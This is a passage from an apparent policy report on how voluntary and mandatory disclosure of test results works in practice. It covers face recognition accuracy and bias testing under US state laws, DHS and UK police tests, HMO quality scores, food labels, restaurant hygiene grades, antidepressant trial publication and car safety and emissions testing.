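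The demographic results offer another way to judge the effect of ranking, because NIST measured both overall accuracy and differences between demographic groups, but for years gave accuracy far more prominence. Accuracy improved dramatically while large differences in false positives remained, even though a few developers had shown that a one-to-many algorithm could avoid them. This fits the finding, cited by Dranove and Jin, that firms may invest in the quality they have to disclose and neglect others. That finding doesn't explain why the differences have persisted since NIST began publishing them for each algorithm. Equal false positive rates may be harder to achieve in one-to-one comparisons, where the software has no database of other faces to draw on. Buyers may also care more about overall accuracy. NIST's demographic table lists each algorithm's overall false non-match rate before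 the group comparisons, so that readers can look at the more accurate algorithms first.

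## Face recognition tests required by law or by a buyer

IntelliVision's customers could have looked up its NIST scores, but apparently they either didn't or ignored them. A legislature can stop public buyers from ignoring test results by forbidding them to use software that fails an outside check, much as US federal agencies may buy only encryption products that have passed an approved test. Such a requirement is conditional, because vendors that don't want public customers can ignore it. Washington State passed a law of this kind that required vendors to let outsiders test their software, and Virginia passed one that required the software to reach a certain score.

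### Washington: access for testers

The Revised Code of Washington's *Performance differences across subpopulations*, part of a 2020 law, requires state and local agencies that deploy a face recognition service to make the vendor offer "an application programming interface or other technical capability, chosen by the provider". Outsiders can use this connection to send photographs to the software and get its answers back. It must allow "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups, such as those defined by race, skin tone, gender, age or disability.

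The vendor can keep the software on its own computers, so it could not object that the format is unsuitable for a cloud service, as Amazon did about NIST's test. If a test finds unfair differences, the vendor has 90 days from receiving the results to develop and carry out a plan to reduce them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

The law sets no pass mark and appoints no tester, so a university or campaign group has to decide that the work is worth doing and find the money. The Revised Code of Washington's *Testing* (2020) also requires the agency itself to test the service "in operational conditions" before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. The agency must follow all the developer's guidance to get the best results, which gives the developer some influence over how the test goes.

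Counsel Stack's *Performance differences across subpopulations* reproduces the 2026 text, in which the access requirement opens with the same words. Evidence of the requirement's effect is thin, and there is little public sign that anyone has used it to test a vendor's software. WaTech's *Facial Recognition* explains that state agencies must file a notice before they develop, buy or use face recognition, and that the state's technology agency posts these notices along with later accountability reports. A notice shows that an agency plans to use the technology, but not whether an outsider has tested the software.

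### Virginia: a score of 98 percent

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from using face recognition unless a statute expressly permitted it. A 2022 act gave that permission, with conditions. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* barred the state's purchasing division from approving any facial recognition technology that NIST had not evaluated. The algorithm must have achieved "at least 98 percent true positives within one or more datasets" relevant to the intended use. It must also have shown "minimal performance variations across demographics associated with race, skin tone, ethnicity, or gender". Approved vendors had to supply NIST's results every year to show that they still complied.

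The 98% threshold is undemanding. In a one-to-one test, it means wrongly rejecting no more than two genuine pairs in a hundred. Iris ID's algorithm, which ranked only 112th on border photographs, would have met the threshold on those images.

More importantly, Virginia's required true positive rate accounts only for false negatives. In NIST's 2019 report, false positives differed far more between groups. Virginia set no number for false positives and relied instead on the word "minimal", which the statute does not define.

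The state's guidance made the first condition stricter and left the second vague. In its *DPS Directive* (2025), the Virginia Department of General Services told police chiefs and sheriffs that every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or three of its one-to-many datasets. For one-to-many algorithms, the directive used a measure with the score threshold set to zero, so the software always returns its best candidate. The measure counts how often the right person comes first in searches for people who are in the database. It does not cover searches for people who are not in the database.

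Counting a search as correct whenever the right person ranks first may suit a detective who will check each candidate by hand, but it also makes the test much easier to pass. The Microsoft algorithm in NIST's 2018 report ranked the right person first in 99.55% of searches, but found the right person in only 84.2% at a threshold strict enough to limit false positives. It would have passed Virginia's test on the first measure and failed on the second.

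The Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* criticised the bill for accepting a good score on a single dataset, and warned of inordinate effects on people of colour. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police, describes the requirement as 98 percent true positives "across all demographic groups", which is stricter than what the enacted text required.

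### What the threshold changed

Virginia's approved list specified particular versions, such as idemia-010 and idemia-011, with instructions for police to confirm with the vendor that they were running a version that had met the threshold. This check is sensible and necessary because versions change. The Virginia State Police (2024) reported that its supplier, DataWorks Plus, used an algorithm called RankOne-014 and that algorithms "are automatically updated during routine system maintenance". A police force could check its version one month and have a different one the next. For quality assurance, the State Police cited NIST's periodic tests and linked to the one-to-one results, but those tests do not cover the system a police force has installed.

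An algorithm could also be approved based on tests with photographs unlike the ones police would search. The list included an algorithm from Clearview AI, whose database consists of pictures collected from the internet.

It is hard to find a sale that the threshold prevented, mainly because so few police forces reported using the technology. The state reviewed the reports that police had to publish for 2023 and 2024 and found none that disclosed any use. It then surveyed 199 local and campus departments and got 154 usable replies, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). Only three of those departments had used face recognition. Two had not disclosed it because they wanted to protect continuing investigations, which the law allowed, and the third did not know that it had to report.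 The State Police reported no use from 2022 to 2024 and gave up its system in March 2024.

Of the 151 departments that had not used face recognition, 132 had never considered it. When asked why, 67 cited money and 57 had not thought of it. Only eight mentioned difficulty complying with the state's model policy or its reporting guide. The survey did not offer the 98% accuracy threshold as a possible reason, though one department wrote that accuracy and cost were "a great concern". Nothing here suggests that the 98% rule kept police away or pushed vendors to improve. Developers were already entering NIST's tests in large numbers, for reasons unrelated to Virginia's small market. The list gave officials something to check and vendors a document to send each year, but it is doubtful that it had any further effect.

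Virginia's 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* has returned to the 2021 rule, which forbids them to buy or deploy face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it. The 2021 rule does not include an accuracy test.

### Homeland Security's tests under aliases

The US Department of Homeland Security is a large potential buyer that runs its own tests. Vendors take part voluntarily, and the department publishes their results under aliases. Its research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, holds "biometric technology rallies" at a site in Maryland, where volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint. Unlike NIST, the directorate tests cameras together with the matching software.

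The trade publication Defense Daily reported that in 2019 a panel of officials from several agencies chose 14 camera or other capture systems and 15 matching systems. The goal was to identify 99% of volunteers. A contractor on the project estimated that a buyer who paired a capture system with a matching system without further testing might have only about a 12% chance of success.

The 2022 rally tested 40 combinations of four cameras and ten algorithms on 575 volunteers. Defense Daily reported that seventeen met the department's threshold for identification. Nine reached 95% for every skin tone, according to Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023). SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports that most errors came from the camera and not the algorithm, which NIST's tests of software alone could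 not have shown. The department had originally picked six cameras, but one vendor dropped out before installation and another during set-up, even though the test was anonymous.

The department has also tested software that checks identity remotely, by comparing a selfie with an identity document or by deciding whether the document is genuine. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* covers the first series of tests. *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* and *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, also from Biometric Update, cover the 2025 rally.

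| Test | Systems | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie matching, first series | 16 | Nine wrongly rejected under 1% of genuine users; the worst matched nobody |
| Document checks, first series | 12 | Detailed results not released |
| Selfie matching, 2025 | 16 | Five met every goal; three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users |
| Document checks, 2025 | 7 | One met the thresholds for both false acceptances and false rejections; another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes |

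Some of these results are terrible, and the public may be able to see them only because the vendors are anonymous. Anonymity lets a vendor enter and learn what is wrong with its algorithm without being publicly embarrassed. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), who studied five commercial face recognition algorithms and an iris algorithm at the Maryland site, explained that their agreements with vendors required aliases. But NIST publishes vendors' names and has still received algorithms with error rates above 50%, so anonymity can't be essential for attracting weak entrants.

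This leaves buyers knowing how much products vary but not which to avoid. Vendors with good results partly fill the gap by publishing them. After the 2022 rally, Paravision disclosed that its software had identified 99.8% of people with three of the four cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally*. The department reported that the best combination identified 97% of people in groups. Paravision's figure probably leaves out people the camera failed to photograph, which makes it a fair measure of the software but overstates how well the whole system would work for a customer.

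In 2025 Paravision and Shufti each said its system was one of the five that met every goal for selfie matching. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reported that Identy.io, Incode and Microblink claimed successes in other parts of the rally.

Buyers can't treat every other vendor as a failure, as the theory of unravelling predicts they would, because they don't know who entered. As in Dye's model, a silent company may have done badly or may have no result to disclose. Vendors that do well don't always disclose it either. When Paravision and Shufti announced their results, three of the five best selfie systems were still known only by their aliases. A buyer could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking each bidder whether it took part and under which alias.

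Shufti has also entered NIST's test of software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, which is voluntary too. A law requiring websites to check ages could lead vendors to enter that test even if the law didn't mention NIST, because their customers would want evidence that the software worked.

### British police test their own system

In 2021 the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police went further than asking vendors for a score and arranged for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the face recognition they were using. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, they already knew from NIST that the algorithm was strong, but wanted to know how it performed in police work. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) examined live recognition from street cameras, later searches of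 stored images, and searches that an officer starts on the spot.

NPL used the same method and images to test a Corsight product. Differences between groups were not statistically significant at the two higher thresholds, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. The published summary does not include this finding for the lowest threshold, which NPL also tested.

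The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the software that searches the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. NPL (2025) tested the installed version, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that, at one setting, the share of searches that returned a match for someone who was not in the database varied widely between ethnic groups.

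| Person in the photograph | False positive rate | False positives per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The 5.5% rate for all Black people implies that slightly more than half of those tested were women. If police mostly search for men, the combined rate in practice would be lower, but the rate for Black women would not change.

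The public learned of the bias late. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* uses police documents to show that chiefs were told of it in an NPL review in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and a month later the council reversed the decision. Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct, so outsiders cannot judge how much the higher threshold would have hindered police work.

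The Home Office published its *Summary* (2025) of the NPL results on 4 December 2025, more than 14 months after the chiefs found out. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had not known either. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told", despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

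The Home Office maintained that the problem arose only "in a limited set of circumstances". But it and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold in use, so outsiders could not tell whether police were working in those circumstances. Officials said that trained officers review every result, and that they had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, which they expected to bring into use in 2026. According to the Home Office, NPL has also tested an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national matching service. In 2019, an Idemia algorithm was one of the few in which NIST found no detectable difference in false positives.

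Because the police already had the software, NPL could test the version in daily use, and Cognitec could not send a better one. Cognitec replied that later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the company was by then selling version 5.9. The police might have learned very little about the searches they were running from a NIST score for Cognitec's newest algorithm, even an excellent one. But a buyer that commissions a test also decides when to publish the results, and these results embarrassed the police and the Home Office at least as much as Cognitec.

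## Health plans, restaurants and drug trials: what was left out when disclosure was optional

Police chiefs knew about the bias in their face recognition software for more than a year before the public did. Outsiders know about this delay only because the results eventually came out. Many withheld results never do, so it is hard to tell how much a voluntary record leaves out. To measure this, researchers need another source of information about the withheld results, or a market in which disclosure was optional at one time or place and mandatory at another. Researchers have had this opportunity with American health plans, salad dressings, Los Angeles restaurants and antidepressants.

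### Health plans that stopped publishing their scores

A health maintenance organisation (HMO) is an American health plan that typically pays only for care from doctors in its own network. Members can tell whether a doctor's office is well run but rarely whether the treatment is right. In the 1990s the main source of information for comparing plans was the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit that accredits them. NCQA defined a set of quality scores known as HEDIS, which included the share of women aged 52 to 69 who had recently had a mammogram.

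Each plan calculated its own scores under NCQA's rules and could then let NCQA publish them, submit them but forbid publication, or submit nothing. For years a plan that forbade publication could still earn accreditation.

McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure*, studied which health plans stopped publishing their quality scores. They could not see the unpublished scores, so they used each plan's published scores from the year before. They ranked the plans on nine measures, averaged the ranks, and compared the lowest third with the highest third. They also phoned every plan that seemed to have withdrawn to check whether it had merged, closed or changed its name.

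| | Plans that published in 1997 | Plans that published in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 329 | 292 |
| Withdrew the next year | 161 (49%) | 67 (23%) |
| Odds of withdrawing, lowest third relative to highest third | 3.6 times as high | 5.7 times as high |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.1 to 7.0 | 2.7 to 17.7 |

The odds are the number of plans that withdrew for each plan that stayed. The comparison adjusts for the type of plan and for how each plan collected its data, because plans that also searched patients' charts tended to score higher.

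The total number of plans in the published tables does not show most of the departures. It fell only from 329 to 292 between 1997 and 1998, because 130 new plans joined as 161 left.

Quality varied widely. In the 1997 group, the top third of plans for immunising 13-year-olds averaged a completion rate of 74.7%, while the bottom third averaged 32.4%. If 100 plans had the higher rate and 100 had the lower one, the true average would be 53.6%. If 30 of the better plans and 60 of the worse ones then stopped publishing, the published average would rise to 59.3%, even though immunisation rates had not changed. The withdrawal rates in this example are invented, but a twofold difference is within the range that McCormick and colleagues found for individual measures. They concluded that the average quality of HMO care in the United States was "unknowable".

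Just over half of the plans that withdrew still submitted scores to NCQA, so the cost of collecting data cannot explain why those plans kept their results from the public. Executives may have thought the comparison unfair because some rivals' figures were unaudited. Fear of another low score is a more likely reason, although the researchers had no direct evidence of executives' motives. Using the previous year's scores may understate the link between low scores and withdrawal, since a weak plan that had improved would have had good reason to keep publishing.

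More than half of the 161 plans that withdrew in 1998 belonged to two insurers, Cigna and Prudential. If head offices made those decisions, there were far fewer than 161 independent choices, and the confidence interval for that year is too narrow. But the 1999 withdrawals came from a wider range of companies, and the link with low scores was stronger that year, so the finding does not depend on those two insurers.

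NCQA's reports showed that plans which refused publication scored worse than plans that allowed it, but NCQA took the better scores as evidence that its monitoring system worked. The reports left out plans that had stopped sending data. One from 1998 covered only 88 of the 161 plans that McCormick and colleagues counted as withdrawals.

NCQA required public reporting as of 1999, according to the Commonwealth Fund (2003), a health policy foundation. Plans could no longer submit scores privately, but the rule could not compel them to submit any.

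### More competitors, less disclosure

Jin (2005), in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, found that HMOs disclosed less where they faced more competition. In the simplest theory of unravelling, the number of rivals doesn't affect a seller's decision to disclose. Common sense suggests that competition should encourage disclosure, since customers can leave a plan that withholds information. The study used accreditation records from 1991 to 1998 and three years of published HEDIS scores, covering 901 HMOs and about 3,000 counties.

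By the end of 1998, 36% of HMOs had an active accreditation or application, and these plans covered 69% of HMO patients. About 30% of HMOs published HEDIS scores each year from 1996 to 1998, and they covered roughly half of the patients. (Jin counted plans by state licence and took the list of participants from *U.S. News & World Report*. Jin's totals are lower than those of McCormick and colleagues.) Larger plans were more likely to take part.

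Accreditation cost a plan $10,000 in fees and another $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. NCQA charged nothing to take part in HEDIS, yet fewer plans did. Collecting the data still cost money, but fees clearly didn't keep most plans away.

After adjusting for income, health risks, plan size and other factors, Jin found that each additional HMO in a county was associated with a fall of about three-quarters of a percentage point in the share seeking accreditation. For an individual plan, each extra competitor was associated with a roughly 10% lower chance of making its first application at any given time. Counties with many HMOs were more likely to have at least one applicant and got their first application sooner, but they were less likely to have every plan apply.

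Jin's explanation is that plans used accreditation to set themselves apart. In a county with many plans, the first to apply gains an advantage over all the others. The second gains less, because consumers seem to respond to accreditation and overall ratings but not to detailed scores, so two accredited plans look much alike to them. That second plan may prefer to compete on something else.

The study could establish only a correlation. Plans that disclose might choose to enter counties with few rivals, which would produce the same pattern. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect voluntary disclosure to become more complete as more firms enter the market.

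### The salad dressings without labels

A 1990 US law made nutrition labels, previously optional, mandatory on most food products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used label information and supermarket scanner data to examine how the change affected salad dressing sales.

Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label and most of the higher-fat ones did not, so shoppers could guess that a bottle without a label was not low in fat. But fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and shoppers could not tell from the missing label which had the most. After labels became mandatory, sales of the highest-fat dressings fell significantly.

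That fall shows that unravelling had stopped partway. If shoppers had assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, no label could have revealed anything worse than they expected. Instead, like the trusting players in the laboratory experiment on silence, they had assumed the fattest dressings were better than they were. Mathios described labels as a cheap and credible way to disclose, so the cost of disclosure is unlikely to explain why unravelling stopped.

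Because the law applied nationwide, the comparison is between two periods, and other changes in those years may also have affected sales. The law also seems to have had little effect on diets as a whole. *Do Nutrition Labels Improve Dietary Outcomes?* (Variyam, 2008) compared labelled food with restaurant meals, which the law exempted. People who used labels ate slightly more fibre and iron, but there was no difference in total calories or fat. Compulsory labels may have led shoppers to switch dressings without making them much healthier.

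### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but now they also gave each restaurant a card for its window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The card showed the score instead of a letter if it was below 70.

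The county contains 88 incorporated cities, and the rule applied to restaurants in each city only after that city adopted it. Until then, restaurants there were inspected the same way and received the same cards, but could choose not to display them. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the delay to compare mandatory with optional posting. They matched inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

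| Change after grade cards arrived | Compulsory posting | Optional posting |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | Up 4.40 points | Up 3.25 points |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | Up 5.7% | Up 3.3% |
| Revenue of B-grade restaurants | Up 0.7% | Not clearly different from A |
| Revenue of C-grade restaurants | Down 1% | Not clearly different from A |

Scores rose almost as much where posting was optional as where it was mandatory. The 1.15-point gap was only marginally significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers reran the analysis with predicted scores kept between zero and 100.

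Jin and Leslie warned against reading this as good news for voluntary disclosure. By the end of 1998, cities with about 80% of the restaurants had adopted the compulsory posting rule, and an owner who expected it within months had good reason to clean the kitchen at once. Voluntary disclosure might have much less effect where nobody expects a law to follow. The study also recorded which rule applied to each restaurant but not whether the restaurant posted its grade card, so it doesn't show how many B-grade restaurants hid theirs.

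The revenue figures suggest that many could have done so safely. Before the cards existed, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its inspection score. Under compulsory posting, an A raised revenue much more than a B did. Under optional posting, restaurants with an A, a B, a C or no card yet all did about equally well. Jin and Leslie attribute this to news reports that emphasised compulsory posting without mentioning that many cities had not adopted it. A customer who saw no card would assume that the inspector hadn't come yet. Restaurants still waiting for a card thus made it easier for others to hide a poor grade, as in Dye's model.

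Higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. Scores followed a smooth distribution before the cards were introduced, but afterwards an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Inspectors deducted three points for evidence of cockroaches and five for food at the wrong temperature, so overlooking one fault could turn a B into an A. Some owners may have aimed for 90 and stopped there, but Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were being lenient. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003, and leniency may account for part of that rise.

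Scores clustered at 90 whether or not restaurants had to post the card. A sympathetic examiner has a reason to adjust a result that has commercial consequences, even if the person examined can keep it private.

### What happened to the hospital figures

Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions to test whether kitchens had really become cleaner. They compared admissions for illnesses usually caught from food with those for other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California, before and after the cards were introduced. They estimated that mandatory posting cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20% and voluntary posting cut them by 13%.

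The 20% figure became famous as restaurant grading spread to nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world. Officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the local debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The three researchers had relied on it themselves when they planned a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and the surrounding county. But they calculated that hospital admissions varied too much from year to year for a trial to detect even a 20% effect reliably, so they went back to the Los Angeles data to see why the original result had looked so clear.

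They obtained hospital records from 1983 to 2009, compared with the five years Jin and Leslie had used, and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses that doctors had to report to the state. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California a few years before grading began. Contaminated eggs, apparently largely from one ranch, had caused much of it. As the outbreak subsided, illness fell across the region, including in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

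| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles began grading | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California, as though those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. They estimated falls of about 24% for compulsory posting and 27% for optional posting, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy in the period. The corresponding figures for Los Angeles in their data were 27% and 24%.

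They also found that the model wrongly assumed food-borne illnesses and other digestive disorders had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory posting was zero.

The hospital data could not separate compulsory from optional posting, because most people in Los Angeles County lived in cities that adopted the rule quickly. "Optional" therefore mostly meant 1998 and "compulsory" mostly meant 1999. The difference between 20% and 13% came from how Jin and Leslie added up their coefficients. Ho and colleagues argued that the correct reading of the original model gave about 20% for both kinds of posting.

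In a reply published with the reanalysis, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was large compared with central and Northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. Their finding could still be right if grading in Los Angeles also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, but Ho and colleagues found no significant spillovers of this kind. An outbreak across Southern California is a simpler explanation.

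The cards may still have affected health. In a working-paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted that better-designed analyses of these data lack the power to detect even substantial effects. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 food-related admissions a year between 1995 and 1999, and a single outbreak can shift a number that small.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and revenue. It therefore remains reasonable to believe that customers responded to posted grades, and that they responded more clearly where posting was compulsory. Scores still rose, but the reason is less certain than before, because the hospital figures were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that restaurants had improved and inspectors had not simply become more lenient.

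### Antidepressant trials: the regulator's files and the journals

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the unfavourable ones. For many years, no law required companies to publish those results. Doctors learned about drugs largely from medical journals, so they could prescribe a drug without knowing about a failed trial that the company had reported to the FDA.

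*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles that a search could find on the same trials. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA's reviewers had judged each trial by the main outcome that the company had specified in advance, so a company could not make a failed trial look successful to them by choosing a more flattering measure afterwards.

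| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged about half of the trials positive. A doctor who read every published article would have known of 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared positive.

That impression arose because 22 unfavourable trials were never published in a journal and another 11 were published as if their results were favourable. The articles on those 11 used methods that differed from those the company had specified to the FDA. A count of published trials would have revealed that 22 were missing, but not the problem with how the other 11 were reported.

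Turner and colleagues also pooled the results to estimate how well the drugs worked. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, and for individual drugs the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. Each drug still did better than a placebo on the FDA's data, but leaving out trials had obscured how modest the benefit was, which matters to a patient weighing it against side effects.

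The comparison has an advantage over the health plan study because Turner and colleagues could read the verdicts on unpublished trials instead of inferring them from an earlier year. But they could not tell whether companies had failed to write up the missing trials or journals had rejected the articles. They also studied only one class of drug, so the size of the gap may differ for others.

In a 2022 update, Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published in journals. Of the remaining 15, seven were published with accurate results, and the other eight were either unpublished or presented as positive. The gap between the published and full estimates of the drugs' effect was half as large as in the earlier analysis.

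That is much better than three accurate reports out of 36. Between the two groups of drugs, leading journals had begun to refuse trials that sponsors had not registered in advance, and Congress had passed a law on reporting results. Four newer drugs are too few to show how much either change contributed. Even under the new rules, about half of the unfavourable trials did not reach doctors in an accurate form.

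### A duty to report, with no fines

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completing the trial. They must do so whatever the result, and whether or not a journal is interested in it. A sponsor that ignores a warning can face fines of up to $10,000 a day.

Early compliance was poor. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and that the law probably covered. Sponsors had reported results for 13.4% of them within a year, and for 38.3% by September 2013. One reason was uncertainty about which trials the law covered, which new regulations clarified in 2017.

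DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured reporting under the clearer rules. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted 41% of them on time and 64% in total, including late postings. The two studies used different methods to decide which trials counted, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. The improvement still looks real, but there had been no progress since July 2018.

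Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which suggests that the main problem was not firms hiding bad results. Sponsors with many trials also complied more often than those with few. A drug company usually has staff who handle regulatory paperwork, whereas a university may leave it to a researcher who has moved on to the next project. An outsider who sees a blank entry cannot tell whether the sponsor neglected to report the results or hid them.

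Neither kind of sponsor faced much risk of a penalty for breaking the reporting rule. When DeVito and colleagues published their study, the FDA had never fined anyone for doing so. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed.

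## Cars: crash tests without the maker's consent and compulsory emissions tests

The FDA barely enforced the American rule on reporting drug trials, so that rule offers little evidence of what compulsion can achieve. The United States has enforced its car emissions rules much more firmly. Carmakers can't sell a car there without a government emissions certificate, and one company has paid billions of dollars for cheating on the required test. Crash testers don't need the maker's permission because they can buy the car from a dealer. A maker with a weak car can't avoid either kind of test, but it can still design the car around the test.

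### Who picks the car, and who pays

US crash safety law requires carmakers to meet federal safety standards and certify their own compliance, but not to submit cars for testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, doesn't approve vehicles or parts in advance, as its *OVSC Mission* explains. Since 1968 it has checked a selection of them each year, buying the cars from dealers and paying contract laboratories to test them. An apparent failure starts an investigation that can end in a recall.

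NHTSA publishes step-by-step procedures for these checks, which makers can use as a guide for their own tests. It advises makers to test more stringently than the procedures require and warns that makers that run only these tests may still violate the standard.

Rating programmes measure protection beyond the legal minimum. NHTSA has run one since 1978 and awards cars one to five stars. It buys the cars from dealers, choosing models that it expects to sell well or that have a new structure or better safety equipment, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American insurers, also buys cars from dealers. A maker that requests a test outside the regular schedule reimburses the institute for the car, according to IIHS's *About our tests*.

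Euro NCAP, the European programme, gives makers a larger part. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) lets a member organisation, a carmaker or a third party nominate a model, and whoever nominates it pays. Paying does not buy a choice of variant. Euro NCAP tests the best-selling one, and the basic rating counts only safety equipment that is standard across the range. It generally buys the cars anonymously from dealers, as Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* describes. If a model is not yet on sale, Euro NCAP visits the factory and selects early production cars, according to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*

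Selecting test cars at the factory gives a maker the chance to supply better cars than customers will get. If inspectors find prototype parts, Euro NCAP repeats the test, and it will not select the maker's next two models until at least a month after customers start receiving them.

Emissions testing leaves most of these choices to the maker. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. The maker runs most of the tests itself, and the EPA repeats some of them. In Europe the maker applies to a national approval authority and pays a laboratory to carry out or witness the test.

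| Arrangement | Who chooses the car | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| US safety standards | The maker for its own tests, NHTSA for later checks | Each pays for its own |
| US star ratings | NHTSA | NHTSA |
| IIHS ratings | Usually IIHS, sometimes at a maker's request | IIHS, but makers reimburse it for cars they asked it to test |
| Euro NCAP ratings | A member, maker or third party names the model; Euro NCAP's rules determine the variant | Whoever nominated the model |
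| Emissions approval | Mostly the maker | Mostly the maker |

### Which cars go untested

When a tester buys the products it tests, it does most of the selecting and can publish its reasons. NHTSA chose 37 models from the 2025 model year for crash testing. It expected those results, together with earlier ones for unchanged models, to cover about 87% of the new vehicle fleet, compared with the 60% it expected in 2011.

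The missing cars tend to be expensive or unusual. Neither the 2025 list nor NHTSA's list for 2026 includes a Porsche or a Ferrari. PropertyCasualty360 (2017) reported that IIHS usually skipped expensive niche cars and vehicles over 5,000 pounds, although makers could nominate them. The ratings therefore cover the cars most people buy better than the market as a whole.

NHTSA tells buyers that an unrated car is labelled "Not Rated" and that its maker must still certify that it meets the safety standards. The car is most likely unrated because few people were expected to buy it, which is no evidence of how it would perform in a crash, so Grossman's sceptical customer would be wrong to assume the worst. This is an advantage over the health plan scores, where a missing result was often a bad one.

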